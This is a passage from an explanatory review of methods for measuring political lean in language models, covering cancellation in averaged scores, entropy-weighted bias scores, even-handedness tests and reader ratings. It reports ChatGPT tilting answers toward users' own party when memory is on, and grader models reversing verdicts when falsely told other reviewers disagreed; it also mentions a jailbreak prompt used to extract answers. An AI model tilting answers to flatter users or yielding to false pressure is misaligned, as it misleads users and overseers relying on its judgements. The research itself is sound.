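For each of these six conditions, they drew 300 configurations that varied the language, the introduction, the wording of the role, the wording and placement of the instruction, and the symbols for the options and their arrangement. They used Latin hypercube sampling, which covers the values of each factor evenly without running every combination. They repeated this at three levels of numerical precision, which gave 900 completed questionnaires per model and condition. They read the probability that each model assigned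 to each of the four options instead of having it write an answer.

Debevc and colleagues also reconstructed the test's scoring from 372 random sets of answers. They found 18 economic statements, 43 social ones and one that does not affect the score. Agreeing moves the respondent left on half of the economic statements and right on the other half, so if every answer is "strongly disagree", the answers cancel out on that axis. The social statements split 12 to 31, so a model that always picks "strongly disagree" gets a social score of +4.36.

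The four arrangements keep the original order, reverse the answer labels, reverse the symbols, or reverse both. "Strongly agree" is then the first option half of the time, so a habit of picking the first option cancels out. The arrangements do not correct for a model that always agrees, since "agree" means the same wherever it appears on the list.

The decomposition shows the same effect. With a single arrangement, a model that always picks the first option gives the same nine left-wing and nine right-wing economic answers every time. Its parts are 0 + 1 + 0, as if it had firm opposing views. With all four arrangements, the parts become 0 + 0 + 1 because the model changes sides on every statement.

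Debevc and colleagues calculated two measures from the model's most likely answer to each statement, to distinguish mild answers from strong ones that cancel. Extremeness is the share of statements on which that answer is "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". Directional agreement is the share on which it falls on a stated side (libertarian-left for models without a role). Random answers score 0.50 on both. For directional agreement on the social axis, they averaged the 12 and the 31 statements separately, because a model that gave the same answer to everything could otherwise score 0.72.

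These are the results without a role:

| Model | Extremeness, economic | Directional agreement, economic | Directional agreement, social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
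| Qwen 3 32B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Gemma 3 1B is near the origin even though it chose a strong option on 79% of the economic statements. Those choices fell on each side equally often, so they cancelled out.

A directional agreement of 0.50 could also come from firm positions that oppose each other across topics. The best evidence against this explanation for Gemma 3 1B is that its agreement stayed at 0.50 on both axes in all six conditions. A model that understood the statements should have changed some answers when given a role such as an authoritarian right-winger. Gemma 3 12B's economic coordinate, by contrast, moved from −2.73 without a role to +6.94 as a free-market supporter and −7.42 as a Marxist. Debevc and colleagues therefore interpret Gemma 3 1B's central position as a failure to engage with the statements.

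Gemma 3 27B's R̄ of 0.42 on economic statements gives an R̄² of about 0.18. The other 0.82 could come from statements on which the model consistently takes the right-wing side, or from statements on which it changes sides between configurations. Directional agreement does not distinguish between these sources, but the decomposition could, since the study has 900 answers to every statement.

### What a centrist role changes

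When Debevc and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to answer as a centrist, its answers became much milder but mostly stayed on the same side.

| Measure | No role | Centrist role |
|---|---|---|
| Extremeness, economic | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Extremeness, social | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Directional agreement, economic | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Directional agreement, social | 0.70 | 0.71 |

On the social axis, R̄ would rise slightly, from 0.40 to 0.42. But if the four options score −3, −1, +1 and +3, and strong answers are equally common on both sides, the ordinary average would fall by about a quarter. The model would look closer to neutral on a scale that includes strength, although it would still favour the libertarian side just as often.

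The main experiment cannot detect balanced answers or refusals. Debevc and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the four options to add up to 1, so even a model that would almost certainly have refused gets a position.

They also ran an English version in which the models wrote a free answer before choosing an option. A search found refusal phrases in only 0.04% of the answers to social statements in the authoritarian-left role, which was the hardest to elicit. Balance is harder to count. Qualifying language appeared in 28.6% of the explanations, but the word list used to find it did not separate real hedging from ordinary careful phrasing.

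### Why answers flip

Debevc and colleagues split the variation in a model's coordinates into two sources. Response entropy is the variation that remains when the prompt is fixed, because the model gives several options substantial probability. Prompt sensitivity is how much the expected answer shifts when the prompt changes.

The balance between response entropy and prompt sensitivity depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. In the four largest models, lowering the temperature reduced response entropy but increased prompt sensitivity, while the total stayed roughly the same. Asking one prompt ten times at temperature 0 should therefore give ten identical answers and no variation within the topic, even if a small change in wording would reverse them. The repeats have to vary the wording and option order to reveal flips.

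Amayuelas and colleagues provide related evidence from free text. For each combination of 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, they collected ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten requested as neutral. They trained a probe on the embeddings of the passages for and against, then used it to score each neutral passage from −1 to +1. About 88% of the variance in these scores was between passages from the same model, language and topic. The share was the same at temperature 0, so this variation came from the prompts and not from random sampling.

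The 88% figure overstates how often models change sides, because some of it comes from differences in subject or measurement error. The ten prompts asked about different aspects of the topic, such as mitigation when the topic was climate change, and for different kinds of text. The probe was also imprecise on single passages, with an average AUROC of 0.79.

In the same study, language on its own accounted for 1.01% of the total variance, but its interaction with the topic accounted for 6.42%. A language that moved the neutral passages towards one side on democracy could move them the other way on another topic, so an average over topics would show little effect because the shifts would cancel.

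Amayuelas and colleagues take this to mean that no language has a fixed lean, but they did not label the sides as left or right. If the "for" side is left-wing on some topics and right-wing on others, a language that moved every answer to the left would produce the same pattern. An analyst has to check that each label matches the same political side on every topic before interpreting a resultant near zero as disagreement between topics.

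Reasoning before answering can reduce flips. In the English chat version of Debevc and colleagues' study, the median standard deviation of the Qwen models' coordinates across prompts fell by 44% on the social axis and 15% on the economic one when the models reasoned first. But the economic coordinate also moved 0.33 points to the left on average. The models used different sampling settings with and without reasoning, which may explain part of the difference.

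### The entropy-weighted bias score

In *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to deal with cancellation by combining direction and consistency in a single score. They asked 43 models survey questions on American politics, ten times each, and coded the answers on the most divisive topics as pro-Democrat, pro-Republican or neutral. If a model refused, they used its answer to a "jailbreak" prompt, which told it to play a character free of its usual rules. If that also failed, they recorded the answer as missing. On average, models gave a usable response 66% of the time (76% for open models and 45% for closed ones).

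The net direction is

D = (pro-Democrat answers − pro-Republican answers) / all answers.

On a single axis, its absolute value is R̄ if neutral answers have length 0. The entropy H measures how evenly the answers are spread over the three categories:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in category i. H is 0 if all the answers fall in one category and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 if they are evenly divided. (Peng and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, but their stated range requires it.) The entropy-weighted bias score is

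D × (1 − H / log₂ 3).

It runs from −1 (all pro-Republican) to +1 (all pro-Democrat). Applied to answers pooled over topics, it gives these results for the five causes:

| Behaviour | D | H | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always balanced | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always refuses | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
| Random over three categories | 0 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Firm opposing positions, 50–50 across topics | 0 | 1 | 0 |
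| Flips 50–50 on every topic | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every cause except complete refusal produces a score of 0. The entropy contains some useful information, but multiplying it by a net direction of 0 discards that information. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a score near 0 can mean either neutrality or inconsistency.

Partial refusal is worse because it can't be detected from the score. A model that refuses 90 of 100 questions and gives pro-Democrat answers to the other 10 scores +1, the same as a model that gives pro-Democrat answers to all 100.

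The score also has problems when it isn't near zero. A model that is always left-wing on 70 topics and always right-wing on 30 has a D of 0.4, an H of 0.88 and a score of 0.18. A model that takes the left-wing side 70% of the time and the right-wing side 30% of the time on every topic gets the same score, even though its answers vary within topics rather than between them. A model with 40 left-wing answers and 60 neutral ones never takes the right-wing side, but it scores only 0.15. It appears less partisan than the first two models because the formula counts a mixture of left-wing and neutral answers as inconsistency.

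In the study, the 41 models with valid scores averaged 0.23, with a range from −0.39 to 1.00. Peng and colleagues called scores from 0 to 0.4 "center-left" and scores between −0.4 and 0 "center-right". A model that gave only neutral answers would score exactly 0 and count as center-left, while a model that answered at random could get either label by chance.

It is better to calculate entropy separately for each question, average it across questions and report that average next to D. The average would be 0 for a model that holds firm but opposing positions on different questions, and 1 for a model that splits its answers evenly on every question. With only ten repeats, entropy needs its own correction, because small samples make answers look more consistent than they are.

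### Numbers to report beside R̄

A study that reports R̄ should also give:

- the number of topics, the number of repeats per topic and the noise floor
- the shares of balanced, refused and unusable answers, counted before scaling
- the corrected variation between topics and within topics
- the part of the variation within topics that comes from repeating the same prompt, reordering the options and rewording the question
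- extremeness, or the ordinary average of the unscaled answers
- a check that the model responds to the content of the questions

The identity that separates topics can also separate the effects of repeating, reordering and rewording within each topic. The table shows what six simple models would score if each had an R̄ of 0. Every row adds up to 1.

| Model | Balanced | Refused | Between topics | Same prompt repeated | Options reordered | Question reworded |
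|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presents both sides | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks by position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has firm opposing positions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips with the wording | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A model that understands the questions but gives opposite answers equally often when the same prompt is repeated would have the same row as one that picks at random. The content check can distinguish the two. One version adds statements with an uncontroversial answer. A model that understands the questions should answer these consistently, while a random one will not. Another version assigns the model opposing roles, as Debevc and colleagues did, and measures whether its answers move in the requested direction.

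## Whether zero lean amounts to impartiality

An R̄ near zero can come from noise or refusals. Even when a study has ruled these out, calling the model impartial takes an argument with three premises:

1. The topics in the study represent the topic space.
2. The origin of the scale is the neutral point on every topic.
3. A deviation to one side makes up for an equal deviation to the other.

If all three premises hold, a resultant of zero means the model is impartial. Each premise fails in some common cases but has a reasonable defence.

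### Topic weights and the news

As the earlier example of economic and crime questions showed, changing the mix of topics can turn an average of 0 into a lean. The mix that users ask about also changes with the news. Suppose a model is left-wing on healthcare (+1) and right-wing on immigration (−1). If users ask about both equally often, its average is 0. If an election campaign makes them ask about immigration three times as often as healthcare, the average becomes (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5, although the model has not changed.

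In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic weighted all the topics in its test equally, but acknowledged that an ideal test might weight them by their importance to the public, which keeps changing.

The best defence of the premise is to take the weights from records of what people ask and keep them up to date. A resultant of zero then applies only to the users and period those records cover.

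### Where the neutral point lies

The origin depends on the country, as well as on the questionnaire and its age, as with the Political Compass. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes a study from before Sweden's 2026 election, in which six models wrote roughly 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish issues, such as whether to nationalise schools. The researchers classified each text as positive, negative or neutral and compared the results with the parties' positions. The models often ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, except for Grok, which deviated on migration, crime and gender. OpenAI's GPT stood out for mostly neutral and balanced texts. But *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes an American study in which readers saw a stronger left-wing slant in OpenAI's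 models than in any other company's. The two studies used different models and methods, so the country is only one possible reason for the difference.

Moving the midpoint can change the sign of a lean. Suppose a model's position is to the right of the Swedish midpoint and to the left of the American one on 20 of 100 topics, and its other 80 answers split evenly between left and right. Its average lean is then 0.2 to the right when measured from the Swedish midpoint and 0.2 to the left when measured from the American one.

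Amayuelas and colleagues scored each model's neutral passages against its own passages for and against a position, so they needed no external midpoint. The resulting "neutral point" still moved with the language of the prompt. After setting aside the large variation between prompts on the same topic, they attributed 62% of the remaining variance to language, mostly in combination with topic, and only 12% to the model. The pattern was similar across models (the average of ten predicted the eleventh's with a mean correlation of 0.61), so switching models would not remove the problem.

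Some of this effect may come from the translations. Replacing one neutral word with another, such as "about" with "regarding", moved the neutral point by 0.163 units. Changing the language moved it by 0.284 and changing the model by 0.085.

### When the evidence favours one side

The midpoint between "human activity is warming the climate" and "it is not" is the wrong answer, even if the public is evenly divided. The earlier model that followed the evidence on 100 topics averaged 0.3 to the left. To reach zero, it would have to give the less well-supported answer on 15 of them. A model can therefore be impartial without having zero lean, at least if impartiality allows it to be accurate.

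A defender of the premise can limit the topic space to disagreements about values. The political economist Andrew Hall, one of the researchers in Harrison's account, gives the death penalty as an example, because people may agree on the basic facts and still disagree about which values matter most. But many questions involve both facts and values. Debates over a higher minimum wage, for example, involve the factual question of whether it reduces employment and the value question of whether the higher pay is worth the lost jobs.

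Measuring lean requires a midpoint even on pure value questions. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus position. They suggest that developers could instead aim for the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly selected people who deliberate and recommend policy. That would give the origin a democratic justification, but assemblies in Stockholm and Houston would probably choose different origins.

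### Whether opposite deviations make up for each other

A judge might wrongly favour landlords in rent disputes and employees in dismissal cases. These errors may balance politically, but an employee's unfair win does not help a tenant who lost unfairly. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot only about gun control is exposed to any lean in that answer, even if the chatbot's average lean across topics is zero.

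Opposite deviations can also cancel across users. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) tested this with 160 ChatGPT users in five states in the last days before the 2026 US midterm elections. Each participant asked the same questions four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

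With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans ask, these shifts can cancel, leaving the average over all users at zero while both groups get answers tilted their way. The shift was small, and the analysis is preliminary. ChatGPT recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, so the tilt seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

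### The case for an aggregate measure

The premise is much stronger if the worry is a model's overall influence on public opinion. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, cites an experiment by Potter and colleagues in which people discussed politics with several models. Although nobody told the models to persuade anyone, the conversations raised the share of people who intended to vote for Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. Stray notes that this is more than Donald Trump's margin in the 2024 popular vote.

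A voter casts one vote, however many issues are at stake. A push to the left on healthcare and an equal push to the right on immigration might therefore leave the vote unchanged. For this purpose, the quantity to measure is

net push = Σ wₜ sₜ eₜ

where wₜ is the share of conversations about topic t, sₜ is the side the model takes (+1 for left, −1 for right) and eₜ is how far a conversation on that topic moves people's votes. An average of unit vectors leaves out eₜ. Suppose conversations divide evenly between healthcare, where the model pushes votes 0.2 points to the left, and immigration, where it pushes them 1 point to the right. The average of the unit vectors is 0, but the net push is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.4, or 0.4 points to the right.

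Aggregates can also reveal a lean that no single answer would show. Phan and colleagues argue that a selective caveat or a loaded word may be defensible on its own, and that the bias becomes visible only when the same side keeps getting the caveats. Their argument supports using an aggregate to detect a lean, but not treating a zero as proof of impartiality, since caveats that favour different sides on different topics could cancel out.

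Stray rejects zero influence as a target, even for the public as a whole. A model trained until conversations with it no longer changed anyone's vote would have learned to stop people from changing their minds, perhaps by hiding good arguments or lying. Whether a shift in opinion is a sign of bias depends on what caused it, and we can't tell from the total shift whether the cause was better arguments or omitted facts.

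### Even-handedness on matched requests

Even-handedness avoids the problem of offsetting topics by comparing two answers on the same topic. Anthropic's test contains 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, covering 150 topics and nine types of task, including essays, analysis and jokes. One request in a pair might ask for an argument in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policy, and the other for an argument in favour of the Republicans'. A language model then grades the two responses on three measures:

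- **Even-handedness:** whether both responses are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether the responses acknowledge the other side.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines to help.

A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score for even-handedness.

Anthropic published the first results in November 2025. Phan and colleagues ran newer models on the same requests in May 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 added scores in September.

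| Developer | November 2025 | May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 91% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 90% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 98.3% (Claude Mythos 5.1) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 90% (GPT-5.5) | |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 53% (Grok 4.3) | |
| DeepSeek | | 82% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | |
| Meta | 66% (Llama 4 Maverick) | | |

Scores within a column are easier to compare than scores across columns, because settings vary between tests. Anthropic tested Grok 4 with reasoning on and with xAI's own system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). It also found that system prompts can noticeably change even-handedness, so the gap between Grok 4 and Grok 4.3 may come partly from the test settings.

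The comparison between Claude Mythos 5.1 and its predecessor, Mythos 5, is cleaner. Without a system prompt, even-handedness rose from 94.9% for Mythos 5 to 98.3% for Mythos 5.1, and refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the improvement came from requests to write funny political stories and to persuade the user.

The main objection is that equally helpful responses can still be slanted. Phan and colleagues also scored "sentiment consistency" by having a judge model compare the framing of two responses against a list of 38 manipulation techniques. The five models in the May column scored only 25% to 41%. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity as a religion, but declined a "blanket attack" on Islam and criticized particular governments and movements instead.

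A model can do well on either measure alone and still respond poorly. If it hedges everything, it treats both sides alike but helps neither. If it adopts whatever slant the user asks for, it helps both sides equally, but each response is manipulative. Sentiment consistency also requires someone to decide that two subjects deserve the same treatment. Phan and colleagues pair socialism with capitalism and Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan, but a critic could argue that the evidence against one member of a pair is stronger.

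Grading is another source of doubt. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main grader in 2025, agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual even-handedness judgements, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked.

*Jagged Judges* (2026) tested how easily nine models changed their verdicts as graders. It used the hedging and refusal measures from Anthropic's test, but not the even-handedness measure. On yes-or-no judgements about refusals, expressing mild doubt changed 27% of verdicts, and falsely claiming that other reviewers disagreed changed 69%. Nobody argues with the grader in normal scoring, and repeating or reformatting a question changed only 2–9% of verdicts across all the tasks in the study. The results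 suggest that many verdicts are close calls, but they don't suggest that the published averages are mostly noise.

Anthropic's test also deals mainly with American politics. Amayuelas and colleagues applied a similar procedure to 12,318 pairs of passages in 16 languages, and their judge rated 14.5% of the pairs uneven. Two other judges passed more pairs, one of them 97.2%, but the failures were concentrated on the same topics for all three. On gender, immigration and climate change, 60% to 75% of pairs passed, compared with more than 82% on each of the other eleven topics.

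When a pair was uneven, the "for" side got the better treatment 11.5 times as often as the "against" side, and it came out ahead in all 11 models. On climate change, "for" meant supporting "environmental policies", which is usually the left-wing side. But on some other topics it meant supporting "medical services" or "democratic governance", and it is unusual to request a case against those. The ratio therefore doesn't measure left-wing lean.

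### Maximum equal approval

To find the neutral answer to a controversial question under Stray's definition, researchers would write several possible answers and ask people on every side whether each one fairly includes their view alongside other views. The neutral answer is the one with the highest approval among those that an equal percentage of each side approves. Stray calls this "maximum equal approval" and compares it to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view.

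Here is a made-up survey of four answers:

| Answer | Approval on the left | Approval on the right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% |
| B | 45% | 45% |
| C | 60% | 50% |
| D | 20% | 20% |

Under the definition, B is the best answer because it has the highest equal approval. But Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. Read literally, this favours C, which at least half of each side accepts. Choosing B over C would make the answer less acceptable to both sides for the sake of equality.

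The difference matters most when one side is harder to please. If people on the right distrust chatbots and their approval never exceeds 40% for any answer, strict equality also limits approval on the left to 40%. The easiest way to meet that limit might be to present the left's view badly. Maximising the lower of the two percentages would avoid this.

Stray illustrates the idea with three answers from a small Llama model to the question of whether the war in Gaza is a genocide. The first concludes that it is not, the second concludes that it may be, and the third lists arguments on both sides. Stray expects the third to win but did not survey anyone, so the approval rate is unknown. It could be as low as 20% on each side because of the hostile media effect, the well-established finding that people with strong views see even balanced reporting as biased against them.

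The main objection is that someone has to decide who counts as a side. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that have serious consequences for many people, and would give each group equal standing whatever its size. This protects minorities, but it makes the choice of which groups to include very important, because adding a third group to the survey could change the winning answer. Stray is unsure whether a chatbot asked about the shape of the Earth should present the case for a flat Earth.

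The definition has an advantage over an average of political positions because it does not need a midpoint. If the evidence favors one side, an answer can state this and still pass, as long as people on the other side agree that it represents their view fairly.

### Slant as readers perceive it

Another approach is to ask readers whether an answer looks slanted. In the study that Harrison describes, Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. More than 10,000 people in the United States then rated the answers for slant.

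On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, which readers saw as the least slanted. Readers perceived the second-strongest left-wing slant in xAI's models, although the company advertises its commitment to unbiased output. These results date from May 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

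Agreement between the parties makes it harder to dismiss the ratings as partisan complaints, but a neutral average for a company is still ambiguous. Readers' average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. That could mean that most answers looked neutral, or that left-leaning answers on some questions balanced right-leaning ones on others.

The researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance. Readers then found the answers less biased, trusted them more and were more willing to use the model. These answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful". A cautious tone might therefore improve a model's rating even if its choice of facts stayed the same. Phan and colleagues' results suggest that responses that sound neutral can still be slanted.

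Hall acknowledges the main objection, that readers may see a false answer as neutral and an accurate one as biased. Neutral answers can also favour the status quo, since a model that presents every proposed reform as a difficult dilemma gives readers little reason to change anything. Hall advises companies to decide which facts and principles they will state plainly, even if some readers see that as slanted.

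### Two models on which the measures disagree

Two hypothetical models are tested on the same 100 topics. On each topic, researchers force each model to choose a side and then ask it for an essay in favour of each side.

| | Left-wing choices | Right-wing choices | R̄ | Even-handed pairs of essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Model B | 80 | 20 | 0.6 | 100% |

Model A strongly favors one side of every topic. It writes a detailed essay for that side and a few bullet points for the other, so it fails every even-handedness test. Its resultant is still zero because its leans cancel out across topics.

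Surveys could miss this too if researchers averaged the results over topics. Suppose 80% of readers on the favoured side approve of Model A's answer to each question and 20% on the other side do. Over all 100 topics, approval averages 50% on both the left and the right. Researchers therefore need to measure the size of the gap between the sides on each topic before averaging. They need to do the same for lean. If sₜ is the model's average position on topic t over repeated answers, from −1 to +1, then averaging sₜ over topics gives 0 for Model A, while averaging |sₜ| gives 1. The average of |sₜ| needs its own noise floor, because a model that picks a side at random for each answer would score about 0.25 with ten repeats per topic.

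*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that may resemble Model A. It is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fine-tuned on responses written from four perspectives, two progressive and two conservative. If the four perspectives were equally common, the slants in the training data roughly cancelled. But the fine-tuned model was even-handed on only 49.8% of pairs, while the original model was even-handed on 82.0% when told to be unbiased. Harris and colleagues did not measure the fine-tuned model's overall lean, so its resultant may not have been zero.

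Model B writes equally good essays for both sides of every topic but usually picks the left-wing side when it has to choose. A student who uses it to prepare for a debate would never notice this lean, which quickly becomes clear in one-word answers. Whether the model counts as impartial depends on whether that claim covers its essays, its one-word answers, or both.

Phan and colleagues' training method shows that a real model can be even-handed without having zero lean. It rewarded Qwen3-14B for treating opposing political requests alike and raised its even-handedness from 82% to 98%. When the model had to choose between US policy proposals, its preferences became somewhat more centrist but stayed within the original model's range.
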